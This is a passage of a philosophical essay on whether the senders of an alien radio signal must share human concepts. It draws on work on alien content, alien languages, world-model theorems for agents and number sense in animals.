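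Roden doubts step 2, but Wolfram's essay on alien intelligence also raises a problem for step 1. In it, he applies his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a hypothesis about simple programs, to physical processes such as storms.

Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that finds swirling patterns, like Jupiter's Great Red Spot, on a distant planet. The spacecraft sends a probe, the pattern changes slightly, and the spacecraft sends another. This begins to look like a conversation, although we would be inclined to call it only weather. The spacecraft then visits Earth, sends a radio signal and gets a reply, perhaps an automatic one from a mobile phone tower. That reply also comes from a physical process. According to Wolfram's principle, the computations in the storm are as sophisticated as those in our brains and machines, so if we call what happens on Earth intelligence, we should call the storm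 an alien intelligence.

The storm has no purposes that we can recognise, but he does not think this marks an abstract difference. He defines technology as what we get when we use something in the world for human purposes, and those purposes change. People knew about magnetic rocks before they had any use for magnetism, and it would be hard to explain to someone from a few centuries ago why anyone walks on a treadmill. If technology depends on purposes in this way, no amount of complexity in a signal can establish that somebody built its source.

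Astronomers have faced a mild version of this problem. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell and Antony Hewish detected radio pulses arriving every 1.3 seconds, and the team half-jokingly labelled the source LGM, for "little green men". The source was a spinning neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star. Groups of four, two and six pulses would be harder to explain as a spinning neutron star, but astronomers would still have to rule out natural processes before applying step 1.

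Still, two equally sophisticated processes can differ in other abstract ways. One is whether they steer towards an outcome, which we can test without knowing whether the outcome would be useful to a human. A dammed stream may find another way down, which looks a little like pursuing a goal, but it will not climb a ridge to reach a lower valley on the other side. A pigeon will fly away from its loft to get around a storm and then turn for home. Such a detour is some evidence that an animal represents more than its immediate surroundings, however simple or complicated its movements are.

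Wolfram is more hopeful about communication than this example might suggest. Since sophisticated computers can imitate each other, he thinks translation between any two such systems is possible in principle, and that some "robust concepts" might survive it. He suggests that dogs might share our idea of excitement but doubts it would mean anything to the weather. But we can imitate a system without communicating with it. For example, a perfect computer simulation of a storm would reproduce everything the storm did without conveying anything to the storm.

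Minsky replies to this way of speaking in his 1985 paper. His imaginary critic asks how we can be sure that plants, stones, storms and streams are not intelligent in other ways. Minsky answers that if we can't say how their intelligence is similar to ours, it makes no sense to use the same word.

Wolfram can meet this demand, because he says the similarity is computational sophistication. But then when he calls a storm "intelligent", he means only that it is computationally sophisticated, which gives us no reason to expect that the storm represents anything we could discuss with it.

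Minsky's remark is a more serious problem for Roden, who holds that some agents might be impossible for us to recognise as agents. Roden presents this difficulty as a conversation between two sea monsters. Scylla says that the concept of agency must extend beyond the cases we can recognise. Charybdis replies that this is absurd, because a concept can't cover things it doesn't apply to.

Scylla has some merit. Before chemists had reliable tests, some pieces of gold were impossible to tell from imitations, but they were still gold because they shared a nature with the samples that everyone agreed on. Roden cannot make the same argument about agents, because he denies that we know of any nature that they all share.

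He does not think it helps to say that agents are whatever we call agents, since that tells us nothing about unfamiliar beings. He ends up accepting that the concept of an agent becomes as indeterminate as it could be. This makes his view harder to refute but less of a threat to step 2, because to give a counterexample he would have to describe something that lacks the relevant internal structure and also say why it counts as an agent.

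### Thin or thick agency

The argument from agency faces a similar difficulty. In its shortest form, it runs:

1. Whatever built the transmitter is an agent.
2. Every agent has beliefs, desires and reasons for acting.
3. So whatever built the transmitter has beliefs, desires and reasons for acting.

If "agent" means a thin agent, there is good evidence for the first premise, but bacteria are a counterexample to the second. If "agent" means a thick agent, the second premise is true by definition, but the first assumes what the argument was supposed to show. The argument looks convincing only if we read "agent" thinly in the first premise and thickly in the second.

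The advantage of thin agency is that astronomers could detect it. If the sender's planet orbits its star at 30 kilometres per second, as the Earth does, a steady signal at 1.4 billion hertz could drift by up to 140,000 hertz either side of its average frequency over one orbit. If astronomers allow for the Earth's own motion and find that the signal stays within a few hertz all year, something at the source is probably correcting for the planet's movement. But an automatic control could do that without any thought about the receivers, and so perhaps could an organism that had evolved to emit radio waves.

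Roden's own definition of agency is also thin, requiring only a self-maintaining system with some "functional autonomy", the capacity to exploit its surroundings to survive. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and learning a skill increases it. According to a review of his 2014 book *Posthuman Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Roden designed the definition to be free of human psychology, so that even something that isn't alive could qualify. Jupiter's Great Red Spot comes uncomfortably close to qualifying, because it has lasted for well over a century, draws energy from its surroundings and has absorbed smaller storms. Roden later doubts that even self-maintenance is general enough, because a hyperplastic agent might have no fixed boundary or operating conditions to maintain.

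Thick agency implies much more. If the sender has beliefs and reasons for acting, it must represent its situation in some way and be able to get things wrong. If Davidson is right that only speakers have beliefs, it must also have a language. But the astronomers can't use any of this until they have shown that the sender is a thick agent, and by then they would already know most of what they hoped to infer from its agency.

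A defender of the argument can avoid the dilemma by adding a premise that links an observable achievement to the internal structure it requires. One example is Minsky's claim that nobody could solve hard new problems quickly without symbols for objects and causes. This premise does not depend on what we mean by "agent", and neither Roden nor Wolfram shows that all such premises are false. But each premise needs its own defense, and it lets us infer only as much structure as the achievement requires. A signal corrected for a planet's motion may be good evidence that something in the sender keeps track of the orbit, but it is very weak evidence that the sender wants a reply.

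## The view that agents could think what we cannot

Suppose that Roden is wrong about step 2, and that every builder of transmitters represents its situation and the effects of its possible actions. These representations could still divide up the world in ways that match none of our concepts. Philosophers who take this possibility seriously can accept that the senders have beliefs, desires and a good command of arithmetic. They object only to the assumption that we can think whatever the senders can think.

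### Alien content

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) describes a community in which people have started to die younger, and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining program medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else. The program identifies a factor and points to some instances of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a disease that nobody has noticed, in which case the researchers would only need to name it. But it could also cut across our categories of disease, violence and so on, and then the researchers would not know what sort of thing to look for.

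In that case the program would have alien content, because no human thought or sentence represents the same thing. Cappelen and Dever are writing about artificial systems, which we sometimes build to find patterns we have missed. But an animal or an extraterrestrial could also sort things by a distinction we lack.

In another example, from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), a programmer trains software to recognise loans that borrowers will fail to repay, and then to avoid the most costly failures. Finally, the programmer gives the software only the bank's overall results as feedback. Profits rise sharply, and the chief executive asks what the software looks for in an application. "Loans that are good for the bank" is not a satisfactory answer. If a human adviser gave it, we would think he was keeping something from us. He must be looking for some property P in the applications,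 and the good of the bank is only his reason for looking for it.

Neither example shows that the content is alien. P might be something ordinary, such as having had the same employer for six years, or a long and untidy combination of ordinary features. In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund compares cases like these to Nelson Goodman's word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain future date, or blue and not observed before then. We might never manage to learn a language full of such words, but "grue" is still the same kind of word as "green". Eklund reserves "alien" for languages that contain different kinds of expression.

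Cappelen and Dever also imagine a case of this more radical sort, a program that makes maps and can redesign its own methods. It moves to projections and geometries that we find less and less natural, and it mixes distances with dates and political relations, until nobody can recognise the result as a map. We could try to learn the data-mining program's category from examples, because we at least know that it is sorting things, but we would not know which marks on the maps to ask about.

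### Why translation might fail

A follower of Davidson could reply that we can always apply his method of radical interpretation and will always get a translation. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt this.

One obstacle to translation is that we may lack a matching concept. We could translate *vel ossa*, the phrase used by the visitor on the hillside, because we also notice when something covers the sun. But suppose the visitor applies another word to some clouds, some stones and some people. We might be sure that it was following a rule, and still have no category that covers the same things.

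The other is that Davidson's interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true, which is no help with a system that has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever think this is probably true of the kinds of AI system familiar when they wrote, which in their view had nothing like desires and had beliefs only by analogy.

The lack of matching content is the more serious problem for the astronomers. If their sender is a thick agent, it has beliefs and desires, so the method can at least begin. Davidson could treat a puzzling word that covers clouds, stones and people as a local failure of translation, but that would concede the claim Cappelen and Dever need, that some of what a speaker thinks may have no counterpart in our language.

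They do not conclude that communication would be impossible. We might find a thought of our own that plays a similar role to the alien one. For example, "ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so the two differ slightly in meaning, but someone who treated every "ouch" as a report would rarely go wrong.

We might also borrow the alien content by introducing a new word, "gloobish", for whatever makes a program's red light flash. If "gloobish" means "has the feature that makes the light flash", we have gained very little. Someone who knows no Greek could stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, and would not learn that those words are about the anger of Achilles. We would gain more if the program's use fixed the meaning of our word, so that "gloobish" meant the feature itself. We do something similar when we talk about arthritis and let doctors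 settle what counts as arthritis. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether we could rely on a program in the same way, because relying on experts may involve respecting their knowledge, and a program may not have any.

### Alien metasemantics

Metasemantics is the study of what makes signs mean what they do. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, for example, "Aristotle" refers to a particular man because a chain of uses leads from our conversations back to him. Cappelen and Dever argue that this is a contingent fact about us. If we had ignored that chain and cared only about who fitted our description of Aristotle, our names would have worked differently. A very different system might therefore have an alien metasemantics, in which its signs get their content from something that doesn't give our signs theirs.

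Their example is GPT-3, a program that produces text. Its sentences look like English, so perhaps the conventions of English give them their meaning. Their meaning might instead depend on how Common Crawl, the huge archive of web pages GPT-3 learned from, extracts and stores text. An alien metasemantics need not produce alien content, since GPT-3's "snow is white" could mean just what ours does, but for a different reason.

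This idea needs limits, or anything could mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex replies that rocks get their meanings from the positions of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever explain what is wrong with this by comparing meaning to a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic activity, so creatures without money could have one by bartering less, but not just by needing haircuts. Similarly, whatever gives signs their content must be able to serve the purposes that content serves, such as helping us assess whether someone's actions are reasonable.

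Some systems might have nothing like action or reasoning for content to explain. Cappelen and Dever would then ask what action and reasoning are for, and look for something in the system that serves the same purpose. If they found nothing, they would ask the same question at a higher level, and this could go on without limit. Eklund doubts that facts about meaning could depend on an endless series of further facts. He suggests there could instead be one general theory of how signs in any language get their meaning, with the theories of particular languages as special cases. If he is right, a completely alien metasemantics would only show that we had not yet found the general theory.

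Alien metasemantics would be a problem for the astronomers because a signal contains signs but may not contain what gives them their content. This happens even with human names. Aliens who picked up a broadcast about Aristotle could study every sentence without finding the chain of uses that connects the name to the man.

### Languages without names or predicates

Eklund's 2024 book *Alien Structure* begins with a story, which Eklund (2024) retells in *Three Kinds of Alienness*. An explorer returns from a distant planet whose inhabitants find their way around as well as we do and have successful science and technology. But they use no nouns, verbs or adjectives, and we cannot restate what they say using names, predicates such as "is wise", and quantifiers such as "all" and "some". A few of them have learned when to say which English sentences, but they find it incredible that any of these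 sentences could be true, because that would require reality to contain objects that have properties.

In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund counts a language as alien only if it has kinds of meaning, or ways of combining them, that no familiar language has. It is thoroughly alien if its sentences consist of nothing else. Unfamiliar grammar alone is not enough. Eklund mentions a language without nouns, invented by the writer Jorge Luis Borges. Instead of saying that the moon rose above the river, its speakers say something like "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned", which still relies on verbs, as familiar languages do.

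One possible example comes from the philosopher Peter Sullivan, who developed a remark by Frank Ramsey. In "Socrates is wise", "Socrates" picks out a man and "is wise" describes him. Two expressions that do the same job, such as "Socrates" and "Plato", don't normally make a sentence. In what Eklund calls a flat language, all the words are of one type, yet they combine into sentences such as αβγ.

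It is hard to invent a truly flat meaning for a sentence like this. "Socrates Plato" could mean that Socrates taught Plato, but then placing the names side by side expresses what the verb "taught" would. "Red red" could mean that redness is red, but then one "red" picks out a colour and the other describes it. "Mortal senile wise" could mean that something is all three, but then the sentence has three predicates and an unstated "something". In a truly flat language, the words would have to produce a statement together without any such difference in role.

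Eklund, in *Varieties of Alienness*, discusses the suspicion that every supposedly alien language will turn out to be a familiar one. If he explains an alien sentence, αβγ, in English, we will think it is only English in an odd notation. If he says that αβγ means that αβγ, we will wonder whether it means anything. He thinks this shows how hard it is to argue from examples, but he does not consider it a strong argument against alien languages.

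A simpler case that supports him is a group of people who have only unconnected sentences, such as "it is raining" and "the river is high", and no way of joining them. Nobody could explain to them in their own language what "if" means. They might wrongly conclude that "if" is either nonsense or another way of saying one of their own sentences.

Eklund's positive argument is that familiar languages already contain a great variety of resources, and it would be something of a miracle if they contained every possible kind. He admits that this better supports the possibility of adding to familiar languages than the possibility of thoroughly alien ones. The argument also concerns which languages are possible, so the astronomers can't use it to judge how likely their sender is to use an alien language.

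Eklund extends the idea from language to the world. We usually picture reality as objects that have properties and stand in relations, which is also how our sentences present it. If that picture owes more to our grammar than to the world, reality may have alien structure, which only an alien language could properly present. He also mentions that reality might have both kinds of structure, or neither, in which case a familiar language and an alien one could describe it equally well.

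These options have very different consequences for communication. Eklund allows that a familiar language could perhaps express every proposition, if we count two sentences as expressing the same proposition whenever they are true in the same circumstances. If the alien sentence αβγ were true exactly when a comet was approaching, "a comet is approaching" would be a good warning, even if it misrepresented how the aliens think about comets.

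It is also hard to tell whether a language is alien at all. Mahant (2025), in a review of *Alien Structure*, points out that if a strange-looking language can express familiar thoughts, then a familiar-looking one might express alien thoughts. We can observe sounds and marks directly, but not their content. So "four plus two equals six" could fit the pulses in every way the astronomers can check, even if the sender's thought has a different structure.

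### The reply that we can represent whatever they represent

Richardson (2026) argues in *How to Speak an Alien Language* that human languages can represent anything that any language can represent. For example, if we heard some angels use the word "flurg", we could introduce our own word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to, if anything.

Eklund answers that F might pick out the same thing as "flurg" but would not present it in the same way. Similarly, we could stipulate that the letter A means that Socrates is wise, but unlike "Socrates is wise", A does not show that an object has a property.

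Richardson replies that A can show this as well. We can let the crossbar of the letter stand for Socrates and the rest of it for being wise, so that joining the strokes says that Socrates is wise. What makes this work is a structure-preserving map, a rule *h* that satisfies

h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b).

Here *a* is the crossbar and *b* is the rest of the letter, ∗ joins strokes, and ∘ joins words into a sentence. The equation means that joining the strokes and then translating gives the same result as translating the strokes and then joining the words. Richardson thinks we could in principle do the same for an alien language, by stipulating that F preserves whatever matters about the logical form of "flurg".

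This is the weakest part of the reply. We could construct the map for the letter A because we already understood "Socrates is wise". Richardson accepts that he cannot construct one for an alien language and that such stipulations may be impossible in practice. He claims only that nothing makes them impossible in principle. But a stipulation can fail. If I declare that my key opens whatever your key opens, it still won't open your lock until someone cuts it to the right shape.

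Richardson does not think alien languages would therefore be easy for us. He distinguishes two kinds of understanding. We understand a sentence indirectly if we know that it has a certain meaning, and directly if hearing it makes us think the thought it expresses. We could know that "flurg" refers to whatever F refers to, but hearing it might not bring anything to mind. On his account, a language is alien if understanding all of it directly takes mental resources that we don't use in directly understanding familiar languages.

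He gives the example of a language that its speakers can understand directly only by forming mental images. If people can understand English without forming images, this language is alien, even though many humans could learn it. We are unable to understand a language that is alien in this sense only if we lack the resources it requires. Williamson's Martians could be a case where we lack them.

### Predicting, translating and understanding

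A small example makes the disagreement between Eklund and Richardson easier to follow. Suppose we show a visitor cards with whole numbers on them. It says *sorn* when it sees 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 or 14, and stays silent at 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15. Eventually we find a procedure that fits. We take the largest of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on that does not exceed the number on the card, and subtract it. We do the same with what remains until nothing is left. The visitor says *sorn* if the number of subtractions is odd.

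For 13, we subtract 8, then 4, then 1. That makes three subtractions, so 13 is *sorn*. For 12, we subtract 8 and then 4, so 12 is not. We can now predict what the visitor will say about any number, but we have no idea why anyone would want to sort numbers this way.

Mathematicians call these numbers "odious", so a dictionary could correctly translate *sorn* as "odious number". A reader who had never heard of odious numbers still could not predict which cards were *sorn*. Understanding does not guarantee prediction either. We understand the sentence "the number of grains of sand on this beach is even", but we can't predict whether a truthful visitor who had counted them would say it.

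We begin to understand *sorn* when somebody writes the numbers in binary. A number is *sorn* if its binary form contains an odd number of ones. So 13 is *sorn*, because 1101 has three ones, and 12 isn't, because 1100 has two. Changing any single digit turns a *sorn* number into one that isn't, so if the visitors send each other only *sorn* numbers, anyone who receives a different kind knows that something has gone wrong. Engineers on Earth use the same method, called a parity check. We now know what the word is for, and we could apply it to a row of lamps as easily as to a number.

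We were lucky that the visitor's distinction matched one of ours. The credit-scoring network in *Making AI Intelligible* has ten layers of 128 simple units, with about 150,000 connections between them. Working through the connections by hand, at one multiplication per second, would take about 41 hours. Someone who did all the network's calculations would arrive at the right score for an applicant but might still not know what the applicant had done to deserve it. We could name the network's distinction, as Richardson suggests, and predict every output. But there may be no description of the distinction that a human mind can take in as we took in the binary digits. If we searched for one and failed, we could not tell whether the content was alien or we had just not thought of the right notation.

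### What each allows at the four stages

Detection requires none of these abilities, and prediction mostly helps with decoding. If the astronomers noticed that nearly every number in a long message was *sorn*, they could treat the exceptions as probable transmission errors. They could also check that they had divided the signal in the right places, since only about half of all numbers are *sorn* and a wrong division would probably produce many that were not. But prediction could also mislead the sender. If the astronomers sent back a list of *sorn* numbers without knowing what *sorn* was for, the sender might conclude that they were ready for the next lesson.

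A translation allows some interpretation, but how much depends on its kind. Suppose the astronomers have only Richardson's word F for something in the message. If they also learn from the message that everything F is hot and that a certain star is F, they can infer that the star is hot without grasping F, as long as F works like an ordinary predicate. With a sentence such as αβγ in a flat language, they would not know which part to reason with, even if they knew when the whole sentence was true.

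To communicate about a subject, we need to understand enough to give an answer relevant to what the sender meant, but we do not need to understand everything the sender can think. We could discuss arithmetic and the timing of comets with another civilisation for thousands of years without understanding its words for whatever it cared about most, which would remain letters like F to us.

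## What agents in the same world must have in common

Minsky saw no way to prove that a capable problem-solver must have the internal structure that step 2 requires. Since at least 1970, other researchers have been trying to prove that any system that can perform certain tasks must have certain information.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps a system's outcomes steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to show that a successful regulator has to model whatever it regulates. (This Conant was an engineer, not the philosopher who wrote about Frege's aliens.) If they were right, a brain would have to model its surroundings, because it regulates its owner's chances of survival.

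They count a regulator as successful when its outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure variation by entropy,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of the outcome z. Entropy is 0 if the outcome never changes. With two possible outcomes, it is 1 if they are equally likely and about 0.47 if one of them happens nine times out of ten. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator could achieve a lower entropy. Conant and Ashby also assume that the events in the system have fixed probabilities.

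Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each event in only one way. Suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes turns on a heater and sometimes doesn't, so that the room ends up at different temperatures. It could lower the entropy of the room's temperature by more often choosing the response that leads to the more common temperature, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can respond to a cold day in several ways only if they all have the same outcome. We can then simplify it by keeping one response and dropping the others. The resulting regulator follows a rule that assigns one response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

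This proves much less than their title claims. An optimal regulator that tosses a coin to choose between a gas heater and an electric one doesn't follow such a rule. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they regard these as unnecessarily complex. A regulator can also follow a rule without keeping track of anything. If thick shutters keep the room at 20 degrees in any weather, "always close the shutters" is an optimal rule, and it gives the same response to every event. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, make this criticism and conclude that a fixed rule is not meaningful evidence of a model. Low entropy can also accompany failure in the ordinary sense. If a broken boiler leaves the room at 5 degrees all winter, the temperature has an entropy of zero.

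The theorem may also rarely apply. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, by changing what counts as a model. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, and while it is working the heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 23. An observer can then interpret the "on" state as a belief that the room is between 19 and 23 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that, after each action and each new reading, the thermostat's next belief, assigned in this way, never rules out a temperature that a careful reasoner would still consider possible.

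By this standard, even a doorstop has a model. It has only one state, so the observer attributes one belief to it, which stays the same whatever the door does. Virgo and colleagues accept this result but call the doorstop's model trivial, unlike that of a detective who rules out suspects as clues come in. Their theorem therefore applies to thin agents as well as thick ones. But they also hold that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, so the theorem gives step 2 little support. Step 2 requires structure in the sender, not only in the astronomers' description of it.

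### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can achieve. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions, and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

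The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can be a sequence, such as "reach room 2, then room 3 on the next step, then eventually return to room 1", or a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is allowed a failure rate δ, which means that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 50 per cent and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

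To see how an agent's choices reveal a model, suppose that a hatch leads from room 1 to room 2 and opens on 30 per cent of attempts. We give the agent a goal that involves trying the hatch ten times. If it turns left first, it must get through at most *r* times, and if it turns right first, more than *r* times. We then ask which way it would turn first for different values of *r*.

| *r* | Chance of getting through at most *r* times | Chance of getting through more than *r* times | Better first move |
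|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at *r* = 3. It would switch there only if the hatch opened on between about 26 and 36 per cent of attempts, so we can estimate how often the hatch opens by watching which way the agent turns. With a hundred attempts, a switch at 30 would narrow the range to between 29.6 and 30.6 per cent. We can repeat this for every action in every state and reconstruct the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

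An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could already turn left at *r* = 2, because a 38 per cent chance is more than 0.6 times the best available chance of 62 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered model still has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. For the hatch and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.0068 for depth 10,001. Depth can make up for frequent failure. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must still have a model that is accurate to within 0.065 if it maintains that rate up to depth 1,001.

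The bound is much weaker for rare events. Suppose an action has one chance in a thousand of leading to a certain state. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101, the estimate could be wrong by almost five times the true probability. So two agents could both be competent by this definition and still disagree badly about rare events.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that broke their assumptions. They trained agents on records of random movement through an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing. But the average error of the recovered models fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

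### Why immediate goals require no model

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Suppose an agent in room 1 wants to be in room 2 immediately and can use either the hatch or a slide. It only has to know that the hatch is more likely to work. It would choose the hatch whether the chances were 30 and 10 per cent or 90 and 80, so we can't infer from its choice how likely either is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a partial model from such agents. They do this by constructing an agent that always makes the best choice and whose choices are compatible with any value of a given probability.

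Building a transmitter takes many steps, so a builder is unlikely to be an agent of this kind. But the theorem requires an agent to be good at a range of goals, and a long routine for one goal doesn't meet that condition. An oriole takes many steps to build a nest, but we can't ask it to build one that fails at most three times in ten. The theorem might also not apply to an organism that had evolved an organ for emitting radio signals. An engineer who can redesign a transmitter when a part is missing comes much closer to meeting the condition, although nobody could test an engineer on every goal that the definition covers.

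Richens and colleagues claim only that the model is present in the agent's policy, which is its pattern of choices for every goal and history. They don't claim that the agent plans with the model or knows anything in a deeper sense. Their theorem supports a modest version of step 2, that a sufficiently versatile builder contains accurate information about the effects of its actions, but not Minsky's version, in which the builder has symbols for objects and causes.

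An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), comes closer to his claim about causes. It concerns agents that have to adapt when someone changes their environment. Suppose a room is warm whenever a lamp is on. The lamp might heat the room, or a sensor might turn on the lamp when the room gets warm. Someone who only watches the room can make the same predictions either way, but if somebody breaks the lamp, the room loses its source of heat only in the first case. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent chooses well across a sufficiently large set of such changes, one can work out an approximate model of what causes what from its choices.

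They assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as when someone forecasts the weather. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect the environment, which better describes anyone building a transmitter.

However, the causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only the causes of what the agent cares about. If the lamp and the warmth don't affect the agent's success, it can ignore how they are connected. Rescher's porpoises could therefore have an excellent causal model of moving water and none of crystals.

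### Two agents in three rooms

Having a model of the same world does not guarantee having the same concepts. Suppose that two agents live in three rooms that form a ring, so that moving forward takes them from room 1 to room 2, from room 2 to room 3, and from room 3 back to room 1. One agent can see but not smell, and the other can smell but not see. At first, each room has its own light and its own smell:

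| Room | Light | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright | mint |
| 2 | dim | smoke |
| 3 | dark | fish |

The seeing agent learns that bright leads to dim, dim to dark, and dark to bright. The smelling agent learns that mint leads to smoke, smoke to fish, and fish to mint. They have no sensations in common, but we can turn the first agent's model into the second's by replacing "bright" with "mint", "dim" with "smoke" and "dark" with "fish".

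Now suppose that rooms 2 and 3 are both dark, and that rooms 1 and 2 both smell of mint:

| Room | Light | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright | mint |
| 2 | dark | mint |
| 3 | dark | smoke |

The seeing agent separates room 1 from the other two, and the smelling agent separates room 3 from the other two. No word-for-word translation works any more, because "dark" covers the smoky room and one of the minty ones. Neither agent has a word for room 2 alone, even though both pass through it on every lap.

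Memory could solve this problem. The seeing agent always meets the rooms in the order bright, dark, dark, so it can tell rooms 2 and 3 apart by remembering whether the previous room was bright. The smelling agent can do something similar with mint. If both do so, each distinguishes all three rooms and their models match again.

Whether they remember depends on their goals. If the seeing agent only wants to reach a bright room eventually, it can keep moving forward until it gets there, and it doesn't need to distinguish between the dark rooms. But if it has to bet on whether the next room will be bright, it will do better if it can tell them apart.

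When two agents meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem in the same environment, their models have to agree closely. If each model is within 0.068 of the truth, they can differ by at most 0.136. But the theorem begins with a fixed list of states that the agents can already tell apart, and their goals are given in terms of those states. It therefore assumes that the two agents draw the same distinctions, which is a large part of what step 3 has to establish.

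*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that can't always tell which state they are in. Surprisingly, the result holds even if every room looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the actual rooms, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. To choose well between two such goals, it needs to know how likely the hatch is to open. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, it can perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world. An alien that wants only certain smells may therefore never need a model that includes the distinctions we make between lights.

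*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses bets to show when an agent must remember more than it currently observes. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for different bets, as with the two dark rooms. An agent that does well on average over many such bets must usually be in different internal states after the two histories. The result applies to imperfect agents too, but only for bets where one option is clearly better.

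His paper also shows that if two agents almost never fail at the same tasks and meet certain minimality conditions, they must draw the same distinctions wherever these matter to their decisions. They can still encode the distinctions differently, as our two agents do with lights and smells. This is close to what a defender of step 3 wants, but it requires the two agents to face the same tasks. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

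The astronomers should therefore ask which distinctions the sender's tasks would require it to make. A builder that had to correct its own signal to keep it within a few hertz would have to respond differently to a steady signal and a drifting one, so we can reasonably expect it to share that distinction with us. This gives us no reason to expect it to distinguish living things from dead ones, which it may never have needed to do.

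### Number in distantly related animals

Experiments can test whether learners with different histories end up drawing the same distinctions. Number is a good case because Freudenthal's course begins with it and many animals are sensitive to it. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* cites evidence that some mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects can tell groups apart by how many items they contain.

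In *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow*, Kirschhock and Nieder (2022) trained crows to look at a display that stood for a number and then peck that many times. While the crows were preparing to peck, some of their neurons signalled the number of pecks to come. When a crow was about to peck too few or too many times, the activity of these neurons predicted the mistake. This suggests that they were tracking the number the crow planned to peck, not just the number on the display.

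Monkeys, like crows, have neurons that respond most strongly to particular numbers. In monkeys these neurons are in the cerebral cortex, which has six layers, whereas a crow's endbrain is organized very differently. Their lineages have evolved separately for about 320 million years. The similarity between their neurons is some evidence that a brain can come to represent number in more than one way.

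The number sense these animals share with us is much less than arithmetic. According to *The Sense of Number in Fish*, it follows Weber's law in humans and many other animals, which means that the ability to tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio. An animal that can only just tell 8 from 10 can only just tell 16 from 20, and it will confuse 16 with 18. It could tell the groups of two, four and six pulses apart fairly easily, but that wouldn't give it the idea that four plus two is six. This number sense also isn't precise enough for an engineer who needs exactly 18 turns of wire.

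Showing that an animal is responding to number is also hard. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* recounts that Hans stopped tapping in response to unintentional cues from his questioner, who knew the answers. Later experiments had better controls, and in the 1990s Jacky Emmerton and colleagues showed that pigeons could tell groups of one to three from groups of four to seven.

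Even without cues of this kind, six seeds usually cover more ground than three and take longer to eat. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* reports that several researchers think number is only one part of a general system for judging quantities, including lengths and durations. If they are right, an animal might have a concept closer to "more" than to "six". *Is 'number sense' a sense?* raises the possibility that the animal is selecting one of several actions and doesn't perceive number as it perceives colour. Neurons that respond most strongly to "four" would then reflect what the animal will do as much as what it sees.

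Common ancestry could explain some of the agreement. If fish, birds and mammals all have a number sense, their last common ancestor may have had one too, and crows and monkeys may have inherited a simple version of it. Their endbrains differ, which is evidence that they didn't inherit the whole mechanism, but they may still have inherited an older component elsewhere in the brain.

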